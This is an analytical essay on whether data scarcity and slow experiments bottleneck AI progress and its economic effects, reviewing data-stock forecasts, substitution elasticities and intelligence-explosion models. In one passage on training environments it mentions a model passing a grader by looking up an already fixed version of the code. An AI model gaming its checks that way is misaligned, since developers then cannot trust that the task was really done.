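# Do scarce data and slow real-world experiments hold back AI progress and its effects?

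## What the bottleneck argument claims

AI systems learn from data: text people have written, records of work people have done, and tasks a computer can grade. Many benefits people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines, also depend on experiments that take months or years. People who make the bottleneck argument hold that some of these inputs are too scarce, or soon will be, for AI to keep improving at its recent pace or to change the world as fast as its abilities alone would suggest. A bottleneck here is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs raises output only a little.

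The dispute is mostly about transformative impact, meaning change in the economy, science or security on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Someone can think AI is very useful and still expect scarce data or slow experiments to keep its impact below that level.

### How a current model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text and other data piece by piece. The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is about three quarters of an English word. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It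 produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Developers train the model to imitate worked examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score determines how its weights change. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. This shift changed which kind of data developers most want.

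Reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region from raw figures. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. The model tries each task many times, and training favours whatever it did in the successful attempts. It therefore learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least two or three percent. The grader also has to be hard to fool, since a model can "fix" a programming bug by looking up a later version of the project in which somebody has already fixed it. The interviewees saw maintaining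 quality while producing more tasks as the main constraint on their trade.

How much data a model needs depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how well it performs for a given amount of data. Current models are much less sample-efficient than people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, against tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model, a gap of at least fifty-thousandfold. The comparison is rough, and one can object that evolution did the human equivalent of pre-training before birth. Patel answers that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold a trained network's weights. He also points out that even after pre-training, a model needs a great many examples to learn each new skill, while a person with an ordinary education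 does not. This second answer seems better, since it compares a model and a person who have both already had general training.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Talk of AI "running out of data" tends to mix several shortages together. Pre-training uses recorded human text, which people write at their own pace. Developers can run short of good text while the internet is still full of bad text. The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), judges that the limited supply of good internet text hampered progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. If that is right, the shortage was real but not a bottleneck, because developers found something else to train on.

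Expert work in a standard, gradable form can also be scarce. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the written record consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, and doesn't include the steps of the job itself. Programming is the major exception, because the code that programmers leave behind is the work. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. Players have posted plenty of strategy advice online, and a model that has learned from it writes well about the game but doesn't play it especially well. Reed admits that part of the case is guesswork, and a board game is weak evidence about the whole economy. Still, the remedy depends on whether the work has been recorded. A more sample-efficient model could learn more from existing text, but where nobody has recorded the work, someone must first make the record, either by paying experts to build tasks or by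 using AI in real businesses and collecting the results.

Experiments can also be scarce, but computer experiments and physical ones have different limits. AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so they are limited by experiment compute, the computing power that a company spends on testing research ideas, excluding final training runs. These experiments can reuse the same data, as Forethought points out, and companies can pay to run more of them. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025. A physical experiment needs matter, living things or people, so it takes time that computation cannot remove. A biologist with a bigger budget can buy more incubators, but the cells in them will not grow any faster.

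### Slower AI, or slower effects

Scarce data and slow real-world experiments could hold back the improvement of AI itself. They could also hold back capable AI's effects on the world. People often treat these as one claim, but either can be true without the other.

If AI kept getting better at everything a computer can do, but every new drug still had to go through years of trials, scarcity would be holding back AI's effects but not its progress. If improvement came to depend on a slow, expensive supply of expert tasks, AI would improve slowly, but developers could still change the economy a good deal by training models on common office tasks, one after another. Patel argues that this can pay even if the training is extremely wasteful, since a model needs to learn something only once to use it in billions of sessions.

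The claims do affect each other. Reed thinks the missing records of expert work will come only from wide use of AI in the economy, in which case slow adoption by hospitals and factories would slow AI itself. Forethought instead expects automated researchers inside a data centre to first invent a learning method as sample-efficient as a person, after which companies could gather the real-world examples it needed within a few months. Reed doubts that anyone can develop such a method without a wide range of real tasks to test it on. Forethought replies that learning methods carry over between fields far better than trained models do. For example, the method that mastered chess also mastered Go, though a network trained only on chess is of little use at Go. That is a fair point about methods researchers already have, but it does less to explain how they would recognise a good new one. Forethought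 does consider data shortages plausible earlier, before AI research has been automated.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the fairly optimistic chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives one of the clearer accounts of the claim about AI's effects. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks how fast the world would change. Both "within days" and "hardly at all" seem wrong to him.

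Amodei looks for a position in between by borrowing an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low, meaning that hiring more of them does little good. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by considering how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

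The answer depends on what else the task requires, and Amodei lists five things that limit even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and more intelligence would not supply the measurements.
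- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a huge increase in computing power lets anyone predict only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, through the requirements for clinical trials and through reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that nothing gets round.

Amodei expects all but the last of these limits to ease over time, because intelligence can also help reduce them. For example, better laboratory methods might replace some animal experiments, and physicists could build the bigger accelerator sooner.

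Amodei estimates that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the present pace. His reasoning starts from a small class of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. About one is made each year, and he reckons that together they drive more than half of the progress in biology. He suggests that these discoveries are limited more by a shortage of talent than of experiments, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes in general. Most of these discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

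That is decent evidence that insight was scarce, but weaker evidence about how long the work after an insight takes. A scientist with several great discoveries may also have the best laboratory, and an idea that somebody could have had in 1990 would still have needed years of experiments.

Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both mean a pace at least a hundred times today's, but he objects to the first because one year leaves too little time for successive rounds of experiments. A great many projects can run side by side, but each still needs some number of rounds, and each round takes a certain time. The forecast therefore depends on how many rounds a discovery needs and how long each one lasts, and Amodei has no measurement of either.

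Clinical trials are the longest rounds of experiments. Amodei attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and received approval in nine months, though their trials also produced results quickly because the infection was spreading fast, an advantage most drug trials lack. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and warns that AI will jam the system unless governments reform it.

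None of this concerns a shortage of data for AI itself. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei assumes that AI will keep getting smarter quickly while other factors eventually limit its effect. He in effect accepts the claim about AI's effects and sets aside the claim about its own improvement. In another footnote, which is in slight tension with the first, he concedes that where AI has to learn by acting in the world, the speed of the physical world will limit its training too.

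### An earlier and more sceptical case

A year before Amodei, the economics journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind research engineer Zhengdong Wang started from similar premises but were far less hopeful. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), they judge AI by its observed effect on the economy. Their baseline is that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded three percent a year, even with the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. They want strong evidence before expecting AI to break that pattern. This standard is so demanding that an AI that mattered as much as the steam engine would not meet it, though it would clearly count as transformative under the Industrial Revolution definition.

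Ramani and Wang's central example is an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI speeds up writing a hundredfold but does nothing for construction, the economy perhaps doubles. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose people want the two goods in fixed proportions and used to spend 30 minutes of each working hour on each. The writing now takes 18 seconds and the building work still takes 30 minutes, so what used to take an hour takes just over half an hour. Even making the writing a million times faster would save only those last 18 seconds. Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If AI summarises the literature instantly but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how soon they can finish the next paper.

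Ramani and Wang also anticipated Reed's worry about unrecorded work. They write that in their own jobs they kept meeting questions that no book or website answered well, although some expert had a solid answer and had never bothered to write it down. The reply they heard most often was that AI would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence would overcome the remaining hurdles. They respond that many of the same hurdles hinder the automation of AI research.

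Some of the essay is outdated. It cites an estimate that another tenfold increase in computing was impractical, and treats OpenAI's delay in training GPT-5 as significant. Companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into computing infrastructure, and GPT-5 was in use by 2025. These developments don't undermine the argument about think-pieces and buildings, which doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. That argument becomes stronger the faster AI improves at the things it already does well. Ramani and Wang disagree with Amodei about whether a few very good tools can get round the slow steps, or whether every essential step has to speed up.

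By late 2026 AI had proved famous mathematical conjectures, while laboratory science had sped up far less. In medicine, for example, OpenAI puts the median time for clinical development of an innovative drug at 8.3 years, and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Trials averaged 89.8 months in 2014 to 2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013. Those averages predate current models, so they cannot show how much AI has helped. The US regulator's review has shrunk from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so trials take up far more of the time than review does. In *AI After Drug Development*, the interview with Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, starts from the premise that coming up with drug candidates is not the bottleneck. An AI that only produced candidates faster would lengthen the queue for trials. It would be more useful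 to predict which candidates will fail, since only 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter the first phase of human trials are ever approved.

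## What economic models say about a scarce input

A short formula covers cases like Ramani and Wang's economy of think-pieces and buildings, where only part of the work speeds up. Suppose AI can help with steps that take up a share s of a project's time, and makes those steps a times faster. The remaining steps take as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

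If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does that half instantly, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine.

By OpenAI's figures, for example, drug development would be only about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast if AI cut the time for every stage except clinical development to zero. A tenfold speedup is possible only if AI speeds up work that takes more than 90 percent of a project's time.

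This arithmetic is too strict because it treats the slow steps as fixed. A researcher with more time to think may design better experiments and so need fewer of them, while a laboratory that can run many experiments can manage with less thinking. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function.

### Replacing experiments with thought

Let L stand for research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, E for experiments, and Y for the pace of progress. Set all three to 1 today. If labour and experiments carry equal weight, then

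Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the scarcer input limits output.

If AI increases research labour without limit while the number of experiments stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative. Only the ½ for experiments remains inside the bracket, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives a ceiling on progress of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and the production function becomes Amdahl's law with s = 0.5.

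| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ, because ρ is in the denominator of an exponent. Halving ρ squares the ceiling, so going from −0.2 to −0.1 raises it from 32 to 1,024. Even a good estimate of σ, such as 0.8 give or take 0.1, is consistent with ceilings from about 5 to about 500. The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. At ρ = −0.4, giving experiments a weight of 0.7 lowers it from 5.7 to 2.4, and giving them 0.3 raises it to 20.

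Most of the debate about this formula concerns a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, without more computing hardware. Here L is the work of AI researchers and E is experiment compute. The research group Epoch AI took an estimate of σ for American manufacturing, about 0.7, and concluded that any such explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, works through the ceilings the formula implies and then disputes the numbers behind them. His objections are easier to understand after seeing what other economists have built on the same idea.

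### Jones on which tasks AI can do

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) tries to quantify the marginal returns to intelligence that Amodei asked about. He divides a research project into many tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Progress depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. An exponent with the same role as ρ above sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones also assumes that a laboratory spends a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible.

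In one of his cases, the exponent is −1 and a third of research spending goes on machines, which is about the actual share in rich countries. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. Removing a third of the work gives a factor of 1.5, as in Amdahl's law, and moving the money saved to human researchers gives another factor of 1.5. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still needed telescopes, buildings and particle accelerators, the gain would fall to 1.44.

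The results change a great deal once AI also takes over human tasks. With the same exponent and an infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of those tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, automating half makes it 9 times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 225 times as fast. Jones counts a tenfold acceleration as transformative, so even an infinitely capable AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research work to reach that threshold. Amodei's millions of geniuses would therefore matter enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. They might do fairly little in drug development or particle physics, if more than half of the human work there has to happen outside a computer.

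To support an exponent of −1, Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a negative value in every one, with a median of about −1. But, as he says in a footnote, that study looked at how the contributions of different people combine. It showed that a weak team member drags down a strong one. This doesn't quite show that a shortage of experiments holds back a clever theorist, though it would be odd if that never happened when the team effect appears in every field.

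Jones's other evidence is historical. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match. Jones (2026), in the talk *AI in Research & Development*, adds that the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while productivity across the economy has only about tripled. This is good evidence against the idea that one very cheap input speeds up everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI, since fast calculation replaces one kind of task and AI might take over most of them. Jones would probably agree, because in his model the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

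Jones also points out that the averaging happens twice. Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy, much as construction does in Ramani and Wang's example. A tenfold acceleration in several sciences could still raise overall growth by far less than tenfold. But he thinks a smaller effect could still be important. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

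### Data and experiments in the AI feedback loop

Jones mostly asks how AI would speed up other research. When AI speeds up AI research, it helps produce a better AI researcher, so each gain can speed up the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power from outside.

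In their basic loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing, and more capable AI then finds better algorithms. The strength of each of these two links is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one percent change in another. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Past progress also affects new progress directly, but this effect is usually weak because the easiest ideas are found first. Acceleration sustains itself if the direct effect plus the strength of the loop exceeds 1.

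Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4 and the links are 0.9 and 0.8. The loop contributes their product, 0.72, so the total is 1.12 and progress accelerates. If a shortage halves either link, the total falls to 0.76 and progress slows, even though AI still helps.

Either data or experiments can be the scarce input, but Cunningham and colleagues place them at different steps of AI development. Data help turn algorithms into capable models, so if good data run short, a better algorithm may do little to improve the model's capabilities. Experiment compute helps turn capable models into better algorithms. If it runs short, a brilliant AI researcher may have many ideas and no way to test them. Buying more computing would ease the shortage of experiments but not necessarily the shortage of data.

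They also allow for a wider loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing and data. Economic growth also generates data. This loop could loosen both bottlenecks, though more slowly than a loop inside one company's computers. Acceleration might also stay narrow, if AI rapidly got better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while a lack of data held it back at messier work. AI research would then advance quickly, but scarce data would limit AI's benefits outside it.

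Cunningham and colleagues then apply rough real-world numbers, measuring AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. In past data, one percent more research effort has gone with about one percent more algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. An extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent to produce another point, since 15 times 0.065 is roughly 1.

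Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than about 9 percent for each point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, which works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' number is very likely too high, so the loop seems to fall short.

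I would be less reassured by the average than by the doubts about the engineers' estimate — averages can hide a recent change.

If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this figure to be rising. But the 0.065 comes from models that mostly had more data as well as more computing than their predecessors. If data stopped growing, a better algorithm might add less to the index, and the threshold would be higher than 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public figures on what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much higher.

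In a newer model, an intelligence explosion can occur even when σ is low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, which with equal weights would mean a ceiling of about 3, yet an explosion occurs in 49 percent of its simulations. The ceiling in the table holds only while the division of work stays the same, and in Tadepalli's model AI keeps taking over tasks, so the ceiling keeps rising. AI must also come to need less computing to run, or the same computing has to be spread over more and more tasks. Uncertainty about this efficiency accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, while σ accounts for only 2 percent.

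Tadepalli chose the inputs to span the published estimates, so, as he says, the 49 percent is not a probability. His model covers AI replacing human thought in research and leaves out experiment compute, so it is compatible with the view that experiments are the real constraint.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on a century in a decade

The scarcity of experiments should matter more for technology as a whole, because many of those experiments are physical. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can match human researchers, it will probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years.

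In their model, the pace of progress depends on research effort, which has diminishing returns because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research effort combines thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. They take the 0.7 from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If research effort depended only on thinking, making progress ten times as fast straight away would take about 21.5 times as much thinking. Holding the physical inputs fixed multiplies that by a further 3.73, to about 80 times as much.

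Eighty times is not a lot by their standards. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort. They think a ten-thousand-fold increase would be enough, even allowing for physical constraints.

They combine the inputs with the ρ = 0 formula, and so assume that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With the same weights but ρ = −0.4, unlimited thinking would make progress at most about 9.6 times as fast, before ideas got any harder to find. At ρ = −1, the limit would be about 2.5 times. A share of today's spending is a reasonable guide to what slightly more thinking would achieve, but a very poor guide to what ten million times more would achieve.

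In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version for research in which experiments must be run one after another. Each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

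They also argue that fixed lags of a few years between research and its results would delay the acceleration without cancelling it. That is right if each project waits once, since a ten-year trial doesn't reduce the number of drugs that arrive each year after the first ten years. The argument is less convincing where one project has to build on the results of another. Five successive two-year rounds of experiments will take ten years, however clever the planners are, unless somebody finds a way to skip or shorten a round. Amodei's forecast also doesn't account for delays that add up in this way.

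They also argue that progress in some fields can make up for a lack of it in others, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth overall even if medicine stood still. Whether that counts depends on what people want from the progress. Jones's second round of averaging weakens this argument, because advances in mathematics can't replace a drug that a patient needs.

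More ideas might also do less for growth than these models suggest. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, reports on work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used four decades of company data. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn them into growth about as well. Growth has still been weak because of trends that affect all firms alike. If this is right, MacAskill and Moorhouse may underestimate how many ideas AI researchers would have and overestimate how much those ideas would add to economic growth.

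### Whether the borrowed numbers fit

Nearly everything above depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured well. The estimates of ρ that Davidson collects range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. They come from ordinary industries, mostly over short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. As Davidson says, it is heroic to extrapolate from them to a hundred-thousand-fold increase in research labour.

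Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use what they have plenty of. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems plausible for software, but much less so for a laboratory that has to order equipment.

Another objection comes from applying the formula to the past. It gives computing and researchers equal weight, so if ρ is −0.4 and the number of researchers stays fixed, unlimited computing could never have made AI progress more than 5.7 times as fast. A thousand times more computing would already have brought most of that gain. But according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which comes to at least a millionfold in a decade. The number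 of researchers has grown far less. If the formula were right, extra computing would now be almost worthless to AI companies, yet they are spending many billions of dollars on it.

Sceptics can answer that the formula uses the wrong input. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because small ones don't reliably show what will work at full scale. The computing needed for a big experiment has grown along with the size of the runs, so a company may be able to run no more of them than it could ten years ago. Experiments would then still be scarce despite the millionfold growth in computing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen, and algorithms kept improving anyway. That is a decent reply, but he gives no count, and the number may have fallen for the world without falling for the leading companies.

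Davidson's best argument, in my view the one that does most damage to the simple ceiling, is that better software makes AI experiments cheaper.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips. Effective computing power, the supposedly fixed input, therefore grows along with the labour. Nothing similar happens automatically in biology, so even if there is no bottleneck in AI research for this reason, the one in laboratory experiments mostly remains.

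The borrowed estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, and leave out the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. A smarter researcher may choose better experiments or stop a hopeless one early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The sample is small, but if the guess is roughly right, a level of talent that already exists would be enough to exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

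Sceptics have a stronger answer about scale. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, clever AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing could find better algorithms but be unable to get the full benefit, or even to confirm that the algorithms work. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers were planning large runs. With computing fixed, they might look for different ones.

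Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly because he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible given how much unlimited researchers could do to improve experiments. This is an informed guess about the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in the low ceiling. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until research labour has grown enormously, but in the table the two values already give 10 and 32 at a thousandfold increase. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone will at some point achieve, within a year, as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

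Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on weaker data than most people realise (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have tried to estimate σ for AI research from price changes, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much each team achieves. That would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

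## How much training data exists and what more of it costs

Counting text is easier than measuring σ, though the counts are rough too. The best-known count is in *Will we run out of data?*, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in 2022 and heavily revised for Epoch AI in 2024. They estimate how much usable text there is and how fast training sets are growing, to work out when a single training run will use all the public text that people have written.

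### From web pages to a date

Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much training text exists by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of plain text per page. They then discard text too poor to train on and allow for a model reading the good text more than once.

| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
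| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Raw tokens | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Share worth training on | about a fifth | 10 to 40 percent |
| Gain from repetition | about threefold | 2 to 5 times |
| Usable stock | about 300 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The last two ranges come from Epoch AI's own summary of the work. Only ranges are available for quality and repetition, so the central values in those rows are geometric means.

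The quality adjustment rests on experiments with filtering. In one, researchers used ordinary filters to cut a web sample to a fifth of its size, and a model then did best when trained on the better half of what remained. Adding the other half seemed no better than repeating the better half. Keeping just the better half would leave a tenth of the original sample, the bottom of the range. A model learns less from text each time it is repeated, so Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain from repetition at five times, although the experiments they cite allow up to fifteen with a very wasteful training run.

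A trend fitted to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 shows training sets growing about 2.4-fold a year. The largest sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens, and the usable stock was 30 times that. At the same growth rate, the largest sets would match that stock in just under four years, in 2028.

They also made a second projection from computing power, in case the trend in data could not continue. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. For a fixed amount of computing, the best results come at about 20 tokens per weight. If D is the number of tokens and C the number of operations, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, and so

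D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size in 2028 as well, when the stock would be slightly larger. Combining the two projections, Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

The date comes sooner if companies train small models on extra data, which they have a good commercial reason to do. A company can halve the number of weights and double the number of tokens while using the same computing power for training. The model will be slightly worse, but each answer will cost about half as much to produce, which matters a great deal with millions of users. Developers call this overtraining, and the model in this example is overtrained fourfold because it has four times the recommended number of tokens per weight.

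Fivefold overtraining takes about 2.2 times as much data and would use up the stock by 2027, while hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much and would have used it up by 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model about tenfold and the 8-billion-weight version nearly a hundredfold. The largest models tend to be closer to the recommended ratio because overtraining them is expensive.

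Demand for training data grows so quickly that even a large addition to the stock wouldn't last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding all of it would delay the limit by about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would be impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

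### How the forecast has held up

The first forecast of when developers would use up high-quality text, made in 2022, has failed, or at least been replaced. Epoch AI says the forecast date was 2024, while *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster* (O'Brien, 2024) gives it as 2026. The 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock was only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that roughly half of such text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than those collections, which multiplied the estimate by about five. The finding that models can usefully train on the same text more than once multiplied it again by two to five.

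That increase came from researchers learning to use text they had previously counted as useless, and hardly any of it came from people writing more. Researchers may find more usable text in the same way. But another tenfold increase in the usable stock would delay the limit by only about two and a half years at the old rate of growth, so the forecast is more robust than its history suggests.

The projected window had opened by the end of 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has reached the limit, because developers of the leading closed models often don't publish the size of their training sets. Patel estimates that a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which could be anywhere from a small fraction of the stock to most of it. Epoch AI's page on dataset trends gives a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2024 paper's, and puts the largest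 training sets at tens of trillions of words. At that rate, training sets would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in the second half of 2026. The 2024 estimate of the stock still seems to be Epoch AI's latest.

Some text has become harder to get. O'Brien reported in 2024 that some websites were trying to block AI training on their data, often after companies had already taken it, and that OpenAI and Google were signing deals for text from Reddit and news outlets. Wikipedia had placed few restrictions on AI companies. If blocked sites removed half of the usable stock, the date would arrive less than ten months earlier. That probably understates the harm, because the owners of the best text have the most reason to charge for it or refuse access.

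New text may also become scarce where AI answers the questions people used to ask each other. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), the number of new questions each month on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9 to 25.7 percent. The loss is tiny in tokens, but programmers used the site to record how they worked around faults that the official manuals didn't cover, and future models will have fewer such records about new software.

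A worldwide total also doesn't show shortages in particular languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets for AI.

None of this has visibly slowed AI down. Epoch AI (2026) wrote in January that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating, with help from reasoning models, and the mathematical proofs of late 2026 hardly suggest a slowdown since then. However, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that a long-running Stanford study of AI found that scaling was hitting limits. Both could be right, because AI development has shifted from pre-training to post-training.

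The projection is about the supply of text, so progress since 2024 is a poor test of it. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get round the shortage with synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient learning. Epoch AI also calculated that developers could keep adding weights without adding data, with gains equivalent to those from up to a hundredfold more computing before progress levelled off. So AI could keep improving for some time after the text ran out, though perhaps more slowly than with more text.

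A bigger weakness is that a token count doesn't measure how useful each token is for training. In July 2026 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were buying used books in orders of up to a million. At 100,000 words a book, a million books hold about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the usable stock. In the projection, an order that size would delay the limit by about four hours, so the buyers presumably value the books for more than the number of tokens they add.

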